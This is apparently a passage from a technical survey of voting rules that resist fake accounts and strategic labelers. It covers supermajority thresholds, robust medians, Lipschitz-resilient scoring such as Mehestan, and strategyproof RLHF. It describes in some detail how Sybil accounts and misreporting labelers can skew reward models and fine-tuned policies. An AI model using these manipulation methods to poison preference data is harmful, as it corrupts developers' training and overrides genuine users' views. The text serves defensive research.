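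The designer needs an estimate of s to set the threshold. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their profiles, and adding a margin for error. If 20 of 200 sampled accounts are fake, the estimate is 10%, but the true share could plausibly be 14%, so a threshold of 57% is safer than 55%. Convincing fakes will pass the check and bias the estimate downwards. But the protection weakens gradually when the estimate is too low. If the threshold is 60% and the Sybil share is 30%, a change still needs the support of 43% of genuine voters.

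A supermajority rule also limits an insider who rewrites genuine votes, but only half as well. A 60% threshold protects against rewriting up to 10% of the records.

### Several proposals, and votes on a number

When there are several proposals, Shahaf and colleagues compare them in pairs. To win, a proposal must beat the status quo by the required supermajority and also beat, by the same supermajority, every other proposal that did so. If no proposal does both, the status quo stays. The one-third limit still applies.

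In the 23-voter example from the first section, C beats A by 15 to 8, B beats C by 13 to 10, and A beats B by 12 to 11. Under simple majorities the three options could replace one another forever. With a 55% threshold, C replaces A and B replaces C, but A can't replace B, so the changes stop at B. With a 60% threshold they stop one step earlier, at C. Raising the threshold makes the result more stable and more dependent on the starting point.

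Meir, Talmon and colleagues (2022), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout*, instead add virtual votes for the status quo and then apply any ordinary voting rule. If 1,000 people vote on one change and the designer adds 200 virtual votes, the change needs more than 600 real votes, because 600 would only tie with the 400 real opponents and 200 virtual votes. With two options, this is equivalent to the supermajority rule. Adding τ virtual votes per real vote sets the threshold at (1 + τ)/2 of the real votes, so τ is twice t.

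The virtual votes work less well with plurality voting, in which each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (2020) reports that this combination fails once Sybils exceed 20%. Suppose 370 genuine voters name A, 380 name B, and 250 Sybils name A, giving it 620 of the 1,000 votes. Virtual votes support only the status quo, so they can't put B back ahead of A, and the designer would need 620 of them to stop A from winning. With that many virtual votes, Sybils who backed the status quo could keep it in place even if all 750 genuine voters named the same alternative. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because A also has to beat B.

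For votes on a number, such as the 0-to-10 caution setting, the usual choice is the median if preferences are single-peaked. Shahaf and colleagues' safer rule compares the median of all votes with the current setting. If the median is higher, the rule discards the highest votes, up to the assumed Sybil share, and takes the median of the rest. If this new median is still above the current setting, the rule adopts it. Otherwise, the setting stays the same. If the median of all votes is lower than the current setting, the rule applies the same procedure but discards the lowest votes and requires the new median to be below the current setting.

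Suppose the current setting is 3 and the designer allows for 20% Sybils. Of 1,000 votes, 300 are for 3, 150 for 5, 350 for 6 and 200 for 10. The rule leaves out the 200 highest votes, which lowers the median from 6 to 5. Genuine voters would have chosen 5 if those 200 votes came from Sybils, but if the votes were genuine, the result is one point too low. Shahaf and colleagues prove that no safe rule can move the setting further from 3.

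Sybils can still block a change. If the 200 votes for 10 had been for 0, the setting would have stayed at 3, even though the median of the other 800 votes is 5.

### When genuine voters stay away

The one-third limit assumes that everybody votes. Whoever controls the sybils has an obvious reason to cast their votes, but many genuine people won't vote. Safety is supposed to protect these non-voters too, and in the worst case they all prefer the status quo.

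Suppose there are G genuine people, of whom V vote, and S Sybils, who all vote. A change needs more than T votes. For safety, T − S must be at least G/2, so that a winning change has the support of more than half of all genuine people, including those who stayed at home. For liveness, V must be larger than T. Both are possible only if

V > G/2 + S

The number of Sybils must therefore be smaller than the number by which genuine turnout exceeds half. *Partial Participation* states the condition in shares of all accounts, where σ is the share of Sybils and μ is the share of genuine people who don't vote:

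3σ + 2μ < 1

With full participation, μ is zero and σ must be below one third, as before. When some people abstain, σ is smaller than the Sybil share of cast votes. Each cast vote requires (σ + μ)/(1 − μ) virtual votes, so the designer has to allow for people who abstain as well as fake voters.

With 10,000 genuine people, 1,000 Sybils and a turnout of 70%, a change needs more than 6,000 of the 8,000 votes, a threshold of 75%. If the Sybils oppose it, 86% of the genuine participants must support it. At a turnout of 60%, the genuine participants can't pass a change on their own even if they all support it. At 50% or below, no rule can guarantee both properties, even without Sybils, because the people who don't vote might all disagree with those who do.

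Meir and colleagues describe this as a tight inherent limit on the Sybils and abstentions that a rule can tolerate. The argument about identical ballots shows why the limit applies to other rules too. Suppose turnout is 60% and the count is 6,000 for a change and 1,000 against. All 6,000 supporters may be genuine and the 1,000 opponents Sybils. Or 1,000 of the supporters may be Sybils, leaving 5,000 genuine supporters and 1,000 genuine opponents. If the 4,000 absentees also oppose the change, genuine voters are split 5,000–5,000. A rule that uses only the ballots must give the same result in both cases.

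These limits are much less severe if people stay away at random. The genuine participants then resemble the absentees, so in a large population the designer needs to correct only for the Sybils among the cast votes. A rule can have both properties, with high probability, if Sybils cast less than a third of those votes. In shares of all accounts, this condition is 3σ + μ < 1. The table shows how much support the change needs among genuine participants, again assuming 10,000 genuine people and 1,000 Sybils who oppose it.

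| Genuine turnout | If absentees may all prefer the status quo | If turnout is random |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 70% | 86% | 64% |
| 60% | Out of reach | 67% |
| 30% | Out of reach | 83% |
| 20% | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The right-hand column leaves out a margin for chance, which would raise the threshold by up to about two percentage points. No margin is needed if the designer cares only about the wishes of those who took part.

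Random turnout is a strong assumption for a feedback button, since the users who press it probably have stronger views than those who don't, and probably make up far less than half of all users. A developer who invites a random sample of users comes closer to random turnout, provided most of them reply. A designer can also allow for more Sybils by accepting less safety. If the rule only has to block changes that at least 60% of genuine people oppose, it can withstand up to 2,000 Sybils at 60% turnout, instead of fewer than 1,000.

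As another remedy, Shahaf and colleagues suggest letting people who don't want to vote delegate their vote. If an absentee picks a genuine voter with the same preference, the effect is the same as if she had voted herself. When all absentees do this, the limit returns to one third of all accounts. But some may delegate to a Sybil by mistake, which gives the attacker another vote. In the worst case above, one such mistake cancels the benefit of one good delegation, so delegation helps only if more than half of the delegated votes go to genuine voters who share the absentee's view. An attacker who can make one fake account popular could therefore benefit from delegation.

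### Whether the status quo deserves protection

All these rules wrongly reject more changes in order to wrongly adopt fewer. *Partial Participation* states the premise behind this trade-off, that a bad change is worse than a bad status quo.

Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, give reasons to treat the status quo as special. People live in the status quo and judge proposals as changes to it, and organisers who leave it off the ballot can impose a change that nobody asked for. In one of their examples, nine voters choose among three proposals, and plurality voting selects the one with four first places, although five voters would rather keep the status quo.

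This is a good argument for putting the status quo on the ballot, but giving it extra votes requires the further premise about harm. If keeping a bad rule does as much damage as adopting one, a 60% threshold has no advantage over a simple majority unless attackers are more likely to push for changes than to block them.

Some attackers will want to block changes. When Sybils cast 20% of the votes and a change needs 60%, they can block it with the help of a quarter of the genuine voters. Rules that favour the status quo can also entrench a successful attack. Sybils might briefly exceed the assumed share and install a new policy before the designer removes them. The attacker's policy is then the status quo, so if 58% of the genuine voters want the old policy back, they can't restore it. A designer could reduce this risk by letting a simple majority reverse any recent change, but a new group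 of Sybils could use the same exception to undo a legitimate change.

When there is no status quo to protect, Shapiro and Talmon would offer voters the option of having nothing, such as no new hospital, or no constitution in a country emerging from dictatorship. If voters choose it, the drafters can return with a better proposal, but this works only if people can tolerate the delay. For numerical settings, Shahaf and colleagues had no safe way to choose an initial value, since even one Sybil may shift the median in an unknown direction. Their rule therefore only updates an existing value.

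### Candidates for the status quo in an AI system

These proofs concern communities that vote on proposals, so applying them to AI development is a matter of inference.

In AI alignment, the closest match to the status quo in these proofs is probably an existing principle in a model's constitution. A public consultation could ask whether to replace the principle, giving each participant one vote and requiring a supermajority for change. The proofs are harder to apply to the first version of a constitution, because the status quo would be having no constitution, which is an odd default for a developer who intends to release the model anyway.

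The currently deployed model could also serve as the status quo. Voters would compare its answers with those of a candidate replacement, which the developer would release only if it won more than, say, 60% of the votes. The developer knows how the current model behaves in use, which supports the premise that a bad change is worse than a missed improvement. However, many improvements may appeal to only 55% of voters, and the current model becomes more outdated the longer it stays in use. If it turns out to be dangerous, the developer shouldn't need a supermajority to withdraw it.

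For a single question, the natural equivalent of "no new hospital" is a refusal to answer. Refusing makes sense when a wrong answer is much worse than none, but it leaves someone who asks how to treat a burn without help. Making refusal the default also makes censorship easy, because people who want a chatbot to avoid a topic would only have to block every proposed answer.

These rules would be harder to apply to the comparisons that train a reward model, because the limit on Sybils has to hold for each decision separately. An attacker with 5% of all votes can cast them all on one topic and hold a majority there. If each pair of answers gets only one label, the Sybil share for that pair is either 0% or 100%, and a fifth of a virtual vote for the status quo can't outweigh the one vote cast.

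RLHF already favours the status quo in a loose sense, because training penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model. But the penalty creates no threshold below which fake votes have no effect. Even a few can shift the fitted scores, which then moves the policy slightly in the attacker's direction.

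## Proofs about limiting what each account can change

A supermajority threshold blocks a small number of fake votes completely. Another approach lets every vote move the result, but only by a limited amount. This approach suits systems in which voters give scores, such as rating a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10, because a score, unlike a yes-or-no decision, can shift slightly.

### Means and medians

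Most systems combine scores by taking the mean. If voters may report any number, the owner of one fake account can set the mean to any value. Suppose 100 genuine scores add up to 460 and the owner wants a mean of 50 across all 101 scores. The owner then reports 50 × 101 − 460 = 4,590.

The median is the score with half the votes on either side, so a score of 4,590 affects the median no more than any other score above it. Let e be the Sybil share, and suppose every Sybil gives the highest possible score. The half of all votes below the median are then all genuine. Genuine votes make up 1 − e of the total, so this half is a fraction 1/(2(1 − e)) of the genuine votes. Sybils can therefore raise the median at most to that quantile of the genuine scores. With 20% Sybils it is the 62.5th percentile, with 40% it is the 83rd, and with 50% the attacker has full control.

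*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (2018), which is about choosing among options when some measurements are false, gives the same limit. An insider who rewrites 20% of the records can do more by turning the lowest genuine scores into the highest. *Robust Pareto Set Identification with Contaminated Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives a limit of e above the midpoint for its strongest attacker, which is the 70th percentile when e is 20%.

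The size in points of a shift to the 62.5th percentile depends on how genuine scores are spread. If they follow a normal distribution, it is about a third of a standard deviation. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) reports that for such scores, and a Sybil share below 20%, no rule can improve on the median's worst-case error by more than a constant factor. But if voters are polarised, the 62.5th percentile can be at the other end of the scale. Suppose 60 people score an answer 1 and 40 score it 10. The median is then 1, but the 62.5th percentile is 10. The table also includes a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest 20% of votes and averages the rest.

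| Rule | 100 genuine votes | With 25 fakes scoring 10 | With 25 fakes scoring 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 5.7 | 203.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Median | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Here the median behaves like a majority vote, and 21 fake voters would be enough to move it from 1 to 10. If the website accepts only scores from 1 to 10, they would move the mean much less. The median is the safer choice when genuine voters broadly agree or when scores have no limits.

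The first column shows what the median loses without an attack. If the scores measure satisfaction, the answer gives a social welfare of 4.6. Suppose everyone scores a second answer 3. The mean correctly favours the first answer, but the median favours the second, because the first answer's median score is only 1. Choosing by the median therefore lowers welfare by 1.6 points. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students could use scores to show how much the omission hurts them, but a median would discard that information.

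The median also needs more votes than the mean to reach the same precision. When scores are normally distributed and differ only through random error, the variance of the median in a large sample is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean. A developer who would pay 100 labelers to estimate the mean would need about 157 to estimate the median equally precisely, or about 114 for the 20% trimmed mean.

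### Scores on several criteria

The median of a single score is strategyproof if each voter wants the result as close as possible to their own ideal. Someone whose ideal is 8 gains nothing by reporting 10, but they can still gain from a second account.

When voters score several criteria at once, such as helpfulness and caution, each vote is a point in a space with one dimension per criterion. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the votes. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the balance point of a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls with the same force. A voter far away pulls no harder than one nearby, so Sybils who cast less than half the votes can't move the result wherever they like.

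Voters can still gain by misreporting, because they choose the direction in which they pull. In the simplest example, which has three voters, the result is about 1.15 times as far from one voter's ideal when he votes honestly as when he lies well. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this factor can be arbitrarily large in some configurations. With at least five criteria and many voters whose views follow a smooth distribution, the factor has a limit, but the limit rises as opinion becomes more polarised on some criteria than on others. A voter then gains most by shifting his vote towards the more polarised criteria. If everyone does this, the reported views look even more polarised, which gives voters more reason to lie, and the vote could end up being about a single criterion, such as caution.

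Taking a separate median for each criterion removes an individual's reason to lie, but not a group's, and a person with several accounts can act as a group. Separate medians can also produce weights that don't add up to 100%. If three voters each give all their weight to a different one of three principles, the median weight of every principle is zero, whereas the geometric median gives each principle a third.

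### When few people score an option

All these limits depend on the Sybil share, which can be high on a single option even when it is low overall. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) points out that some options will have no genuine votes, so a single fake vote becomes the median. One vote can also swing the median when many people have voted. If 1,000 people score an answer 0 and 1,000 score it 10, one more vote can move the median to either score.

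They therefore propose a different guarantee, Lipschitz resilience. A rule is L-Lipschitz resilient if removing any one voter changes the score of each option by at most L, whatever the voters have reported, so F fake accounts can move a score by at most F × L. The guarantee holds even if every vote on an option is fake. The mean, median and trimmed mean do not provide it.

Their simplest rule that does is the quadratically regularized median, which is the number z that minimises

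z²/(2L) + sum over all voters of |z − voter's score|

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The first term works like a spring attached to zero. Each vote pulls z towards itself with a force of 1, and the spring pulls back with a force of z/L. The forces balance when

z = L × (number of votes above z − number of votes below z)

unless z comes to rest exactly on somebody's score. An extra vote changes the balance of forces by at most 1, so it moves z by at most L. The table gives results for L = 0.1 and scores between −10 and 10.

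| Votes | Median | Regularized median |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fakes score 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 50 genuine voters score 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 genuine voters score 10, 20 fakes score −10 | 10 | 3 |
| 1,000 genuine voters score 10, 20 fakes score −10 | 10 | 10 |
| 500 genuine voters score 10, 500 score −10, 20 fakes score 10 | 10 | 2 |

The second row shows how the limit affects genuine voters when there are no fakes. Fifty genuine voters all think the answer deserves a 10, but it gets a 5. It would take 100 of them to reach 10. No other L-resilient rule could give the answer more than 5, because an option without votes starts at zero and each vote can add at most L, which is 0.1 here. On an option that nobody else has scored, fakes and genuine voters need the same number of accounts to reach a given score. Lowering L to 0.01 would hold the 20 fakes to 0.2, but a unanimous group of genuine voters would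 need 1,000 members to reach 10.

In the last row, genuine voters are evenly divided, and each fake moves the result by the full 0.1. Each would move it just as far with a million genuine voters, so 100 fakes could take the score from 0 to 10. With scores restricted to the same range, those 100 fakes would move the mean of a million votes by only 0.001. A fixed limit per account is most useful for options with few votes, and can be worse than an ordinary mean for divisive options with many votes.

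A small change in a score can also have a large effect if the developer picks the option with the highest score. Suppose A leads B by 1 point. In the worst case, each fake account lowers A by 0.1 and raises B by 0.1, so six accounts put B ahead.

### Getting the mean back

Allouah and colleagues also designed a resilient rule that preserves intensity of preference once enough people vote. The Lipschitz-robustified mean of n scores takes three steps:

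1. Find the regularized median, using L/4 in place of L.
2. Move any score that is more than L × n/4 away from this centre to exactly that distance.
3. Take the mean of the adjusted scores.

Removing a voter moves the centre by at most L/4 and changes the permitted distance by L/4. Each of these changes shifts the final mean by at most L/4. Losing the voter's own adjusted score shifts it by at most another L/2, so the total shift is at most L.

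The permitted distance grows with the number of voters, so the rule eventually stops adjusting genuine scores. If all scores lie within D of zero, the result equals the ordinary mean once there are at least 8D/L voters. For L = 0.1 and D = 10, that is 800 voters.

Suppose again that 60% of voters score an answer 1 and 40% score it 10. With 100 voters, the centre is 1 and the permitted distance is 2.5, so the rule lowers every 10 to 3.5 and returns 2.0. With 360 or more voters, the rule leaves the 10s unchanged and returns 4.6. This threshold is lower than the 800 voters required for the theorem to cover every case.

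If 20 fake accounts join 800 genuine voters and each reports a score of a million, the result rises to 5.0, an increase well below the 2 points that the guarantee allows. If the website also rejects scores above 10, the fake accounts can raise the result only to 4.7, so a developer has good reason to use both protections.

### Voters who use different scales

Some people give nearly everything an 8 or a 9, while others rarely go above 6. This matters little if everyone scores every option. When people score different options, an option can rank highly just because generous voters happened to score it.

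Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method can always recover a unanimous view if it rescales each voter's scores without using anyone else's. In their example, four options have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters score only the first three options, as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score only the last three, as 0, 4 and 6. The two groups agree completely but use different scales. Stretching each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 turns the first group's into 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's into 0, 2/3 and 1. Averaging the scores for each option then gives 0, 1/6, 5/6 and 1, so the middle gap is four times as large as the outer ones, when it should be twice as large.

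Their algorithm, Mehestan, compares voters with one another:

1. It stretches each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of voters, it compares how far apart they place the options they have both scored. The robustified mean of these ratios gives each voter a scaling factor. In the example, both groups put a gap of 2/3 between the second and third options, so the factors are equal.
3. It compares the levels of the rescaled scores in the same way. The second group is 1/3 lower on the shared options, so with enough voters the first group moves down by 1/6 and the second moves up by 1/6.
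4. For each option, it takes the regularized median of the adjusted scores. They are now −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, with the gaps in the right proportions.

A fake account can interfere at every step of Mehestan. To keep the account's total effect within L, Mehestan runs each robust calculation with L/7 in place of L. Distorted scaling factors can contribute up to L/7, distorted levels up to 5L/7, and the account's own vote in the last step up to L/7.

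Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a unanimous view if every two voters share at least two options that both of them score differently, and if each option has at least

(8/L) × (largest gap between true scores / smallest nonzero gap)²

votes. In the four-option example with L = 0.1, this comes to 1,280 votes per option. The real requirement is probably seven times higher, because the proof applies the recovery condition for the robustified mean with L, although the algorithm runs it with L/7.

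These numbers are far too pessimistic for typical data. Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 options with normally distributed true scores. Some of those scores are nearly equal, so the formula would require well over a billion votes per option. Each simulated voter scored between 2.5% and 20% of the options, on a randomly chosen personal scale. To make the missing scores harder to handle, half the voters could not score the best fifth of the options, and the other half could not score the worst fifth. They measured success by the correlation between the algorithm's scores and the true ones, averaged over 20 runs.

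When voters scored enough options, Mehestan recovered the true scores almost perfectly, unlike the simpler method of rescaling each voter separately before taking medians. When voters scored very few options, Mehestan did worse than the simpler method because too few voters had scored the same options. Setting L to 0.1 instead of removing the limit reduced the correlation with the true scores only slightly.

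The attack test was harsher than the share of malicious accounts suggests. These accounts made up at most 14% of voters, but each scored all 300 options, while a genuine voter scored about 8% of them, so attackers cast half of all votes at 7% of accounts and about two thirds at 14%. Mehestan with L = 0.1 withstood this better than the version without a limit, in which attackers could distort everyone's scaling factors. However, the attackers all submitted the same random scores and did not target a particular option. The genuine voters also agreed about everything except the scale, so the experiment does not measure what is given up for resilience when people disagree.

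In *Solidago*, Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2022) tested a modified Mehestan inside a larger scoring system. The test included genuine users who only partly agreed and attackers who scored everything the opposite way. Smaller values of L gave more protection, while larger values gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

Disagreement among voters may impose a more basic limit. Allouah and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover a view shared by only a majority of active voters. To see why this is plausible, suppose 501 voters rank the options one way and 499 rank them the opposite way. If two people change sides, the ranking has to reverse, but with L = 0.1 those two can move each score by at most 0.4. A resilient rule could therefore follow the majority only by keeping all the scores close together whenever the vote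 is close. That might be acceptable for a model trained on such scores, since training would change it little on questions that divide people evenly.

### A limit per account is not a limit per person

Someone with 1,000 accounts can move a score by up to 100 points at L = 0.1, far more than most scales allow. The cost of the accounts is what protects the result. If each costs 10 cents, moving one score by a point costs at least a dollar. Wagman and Conitzer's rule for costly votes relies on the same idea. Under Lipschitz resilience, however, L applies to each option separately, so an account that scores 300 answers might move all 300 by 0.1, which makes it much better value for the attacker.

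Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, prove a weaker guarantee for a setting closer to RLHF. They fit scores to comparisons and ratings with an extended Bradley–Terry model and a penalty that pulls the scores towards zero. Adding or removing one comparison then changes the scores by a limited amount. A stronger penalty lowers this limit but makes the scores fit genuine data less well. Because the limit applies to each comparison, an account that submits 500 comparisons has up to 500 times the influence of an account that submits one. To limit each account's influence, a developer would also have to cap comparisons per account. The proof assumes that scores are a linear function of fixed features, which is not true of a reward model trained as a full neural network.

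Online organisations that give people votes based on the tokens they own have had a similar problem. Some use quadratic voting, in which a wallet's votes equal the square root of its holdings, so a wallet with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that large holders can escape such rules by splitting their tokens among many wallets. If each extra wallet costs one token in fees, a holder with 10,000 tokens does best by opening 5,000 wallets with one token left in each, which gives him 5,000 votes instead of 100.

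One remedy is to give new accounts very little weight until they earn more. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes this for knowledge bases that AI agents maintain together, and proves that an attacker's extra influence grows at most in proportion to the number of fake accounts times the minimum weight. But an attacker with enough fake accounts can still outweigh the established agents, and a waiting period does little to stop a patient attacker.

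Hoang and colleagues go further and limit the total weight that fakes can have. Their system starts from users with email addresses that are hard to obtain in bulk, such as those of an international organisation, and lets users vouch for one another. With the settings they use, a user's vouches together add at most four times that user's own trust to the rest of the network. Someone with the maximum trust of 1 can therefore add at most 4 units, however many fakes they vouch for.

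Genuine newcomers often know nobody who could vouch for them, so the system also gives untrusted accounts a small vote. For each option, the combined extra weight of these accounts can't exceed 2 plus 10% of the trusted weight. If trusted users with a combined weight of 50 have scored an answer, the untrusted accounts share at most 7. At L = 0.1, the value used in practice, their votes can move the score by at most 0.7, however many accounts there are.

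This comes close to a limit per person, but fake accounts can dilute the votes of genuine newcomers. In this example, 50 genuine newcomers would normally have 0.14 of a vote each. If an attacker adds 1,000 fakes, everyone's share falls below 0.007, and the 50 newcomers together have a third of one vote.

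## Proofs about training from the feedback of strategic people and groups

In RLHF, the developer trains a policy with the combined votes, so a voter who cares about the final policy can plan for the training as well as the vote. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who do this.

In their model, k labelers each compare n assigned pairs of answers. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as its accuracy or length, and each labeler has private weights. Labelers choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, based on the difference in reward. A dishonest labeler picks false weights and chooses as someone with those weights would. Strategyproofness here means that a labeler never gets a better policy, on average, by using false weights instead of the true ones, whatever data the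 others supply.

### One labeler against five

The natural way to maximise social welfare is to estimate everyone's weights, add them up and choose the policy with the highest total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single labeler can ruin this method. The following numbers illustrate their construction.

| Answer | Accuracy | Bullet points | Mentions of a product |
|---|---|---|---|
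| A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Five labelers give accuracy a weight of 1 and care about nothing else. The sixth cares only about mentions of his product. If he answers honestly, A wins easily. If he pretends to give bullet points a weight of 5, B wins with a total of 5 to A's 4.95. He gains 0.01, and average welfare falls from 0.825 to less than 0.002.

The liar claims to put a large weight on a feature that nobody cares about, so nobody else's votes offset the lie. The attack works with any number of labelers, as long as the method accepts a weight as large as everyone else's combined. To claim a large weight, the liar only has to choose very consistently. Someone with a weight of 1 chooses the answer with one more unit of a feature 73% of the time, and someone with a weight of 5 does so 99.3% of the time. Capping the weights would limit the attack, but it would also limit the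 influence of people who do feel strongly.

MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the satisfaction of the least satisfied labeler, has a similar weakness. In one example, a labeler raises his reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by pretending to dislike a feature he is indifferent to.

### The price of making honesty pay

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that preventing such lies can greatly reduce welfare. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are k labelers, every strategyproof method has cases in which its welfare is about (k − 1)/k below the optimum and at most about 1/k of it. The loss is about 0.83 with six labelers and 0.999 with 1,000.

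The proof turns training into an election. Each answer has a feature of its own, so a labeler's weights can express any ranking of the answers. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, leaves only two kinds of strategyproof rule if chance plays no part:

1. A dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worthless to everyone else, while everyone else's favourite is almost as good for the dictator. The rule achieves a welfare of 1/k when nearly 1 was possible.
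2. A rule that can produce at most two results. Everyone may consider both of them worthless.

If the rule may use chance, a later theorem by Gibbard allows lotteries over these two kinds of rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a case where every voter has a different favourite but all share a second choice that is almost as good. A randomly drawn dictator would pick their own favourite, which satisfies one person, over the shared second choice, which would satisfy everyone. Rules with only two possible results don't solve this problem, because many options could be the shared second choice and such a rule will usually miss it.

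This worst-case result requires at least three options and voters who may hold any preferences. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof and loses nothing when nobody manipulates the vote and everyone cares equally about the outcome. The theorem also covers methods under which nobody can gain from lying or from opening extra accounts. These methods are strategyproof, so their worst-case loss is at least as large as the theorem's bound.

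### The pessimistic median, line by line

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the available policies form a hyperrectangle, which is a box with one dimension per feature. The developer can then set the model's average caution, length and so on independently, each anywhere between its limits. For this case they propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that makes a labeler's recorded choices most probable:

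1. Fit separate weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Around each labeler's estimate, draw a region that very probably contains the weights behind the answers. Its radius is roughly √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where d is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance of error.
3. Pick one point from each labeler's region and take the median weight for each feature. Collect all the medians that different picks can produce.
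4. Score each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

Suppose five labelers give caution weights of 3, 2, 1, −1 and −4. The median is 1, so the algorithm makes the model as cautious as possible. If the last labeler claims −400 instead of −4, the mean becomes negative but the median doesn't change. Now suppose the third labeler's weight is known only to be between −0.5 and 2.5. The median could then be anything from −0.5 to 2. If the policy can set caution between −1 and 1, the algorithm chooses 0, because any other setting could be harmful.

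In a box, the policy goes to the upper limit of a feature if the median weight is positive, and to the lower limit if it is negative. With precise estimates, the algorithm is therefore a majority vote on each feature, and a labeler can do no better than vote honestly on every one.

This argument fails without the box. Suppose the model can give only two answers. The first scores 0.5 on both accuracy and friendliness, and the second scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on friendliness. Three labelers have weights of (1, 0.4), (0.5, 1) and (3, 0.6) on the two features. The medians are 1 and 0.6, so the first answer wins by 0.80 to 0.75. The first labeler prefers the second answer, and he can make it win by claiming a weight of 3 on accuracy, which raises that median to 3. Real models face many such trade-offs. For example, no answer can be both as brief and as thorough as possible.

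Even in a box, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, a labeler's gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

Lying can still bring some gain because estimation error can give a weak preference the wrong sign. A labeler who slightly favours caution may benefit from pretending to favour it strongly. Halving the limit on this gain takes about four times as many comparisons per labeler. The factor κ is large if the labeler's assigned pairs provide little information about some policy the model could adopt. Guarantees for honest data usually depend only on how well the data cover the best policy, but a liar might steer training towards any policy, so the data must cover all of them. Labelers can't change κ by lying, because it depends on the pairs they receive, not their answers.

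If everyone answers honestly, the loss of welfare is at most

constant × √(d·log(k/δ)/k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The same limit holds if labelers follow any strategy that is never worse for them than another.

The second term covers estimation error and has a factor of k. To keep this term constant while doubling the number of labelers, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The factor remains even when all the labelers have identical preferences, although pooling their data would then make an ordinary method more accurate. The actual loss may be smaller than these limits, but the limits are lower for a few people who label a lot than for a crowd that clicks a feedback button once or twice.

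The first term covers the difference between the median and the mean. The proof treats this difference as sampling error that shrinks as labelers are added, which is correct if weights are spread symmetrically around their average but not if preferences are skewed. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. The mean is 1 and the median is −1, however many labelers there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the algorithm sets it to −1, which gives a welfare of −1. Setting it to 1 would have given a welfare of 1. A plain median discards the strong preferences of a minority for the same reason.

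### One misreporter with many accounts

The incentive theorem applies when one person misreports one set of labels while everyone else's data stays fixed, so it doesn't cover a person who controls several of the k accounts.

With precise estimates and a box of policies, someone who owns several accounts still does best by voting for what he wants with all of them. But he also gains from owning them, as he would under any other majority vote. If 5,200 genuine labelers want more caution and 4,800 want less, 401 fake accounts voting for less turn the median negative, and the model goes from as cautious as possible to as incautious as possible.

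The pessimistic step also lets an attacker cancel a genuine majority by having accounts answer at random, though random answers can't reverse it. If 401 accounts answer at random, their estimated weights are close to zero and could have either sign. The median's sign then becomes uncertain too, so the algorithm leaves caution at its neutral setting.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models a platform that updates each worker's weight after every round, so that honest workers gain more influence or pay in the long run than dishonest ones. This could suit paid labelers, who return for many rounds. It would protect less against someone who can abandon a distrusted account and open a new one at the starting weight.

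### Giving each group its share

In a close majority vote, a few fake voters can reverse the result. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a policy that changes gradually with the vote share. If 52% of voters prefer A, the model should answer A about 52% of the time.

They group voters by their favourite answer and write w for a group's share of the population. They then define two axioms:

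- Population-proportional alignment: the policy gives each group's favourite at least α × w of the probability. The factor α may depend on what the voters want, but it must be greater than 0, and α = 1 is perfect proportionality.
- Population-bounded manipulability: if one group misreports its rankings, its favourite gets a probability of at most γ₁ × w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two numbers add up to 1. A group can therefore make its favourite certain only if it is the whole population.

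Standard RLHF fails both axioms if training pushes the policy all the way to the highest reward. A group with 50.1% support gets everything, leaving nothing for a group with 49.9%, so α is 0. For the second axiom, Kim and colleagues give an example where 30% of voters rank the options A, B, C, 45% rank them B, A, C, and 25% rank them C, A, B. A wins the Borda count with 1.30 points per voter to B's 1.20. If the 45% who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 0.85 and B wins outright.

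Nash learning, a newer method, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head votes. Suppose the groups favouring A, B and C have shares of about 34%, 32% and 33%, and the members of each group are evenly split over the other two options. A narrowly beats both rivals, so Nash learning always chooses it. Now suppose all members of the C group falsely claim to prefer B to A. B then beats A by a wide margin, A still narrowly beats C, and C narrowly beats B. Nash learning now chooses C 94% of the time, and this approaches 100% as the groups become closer to equal in size.

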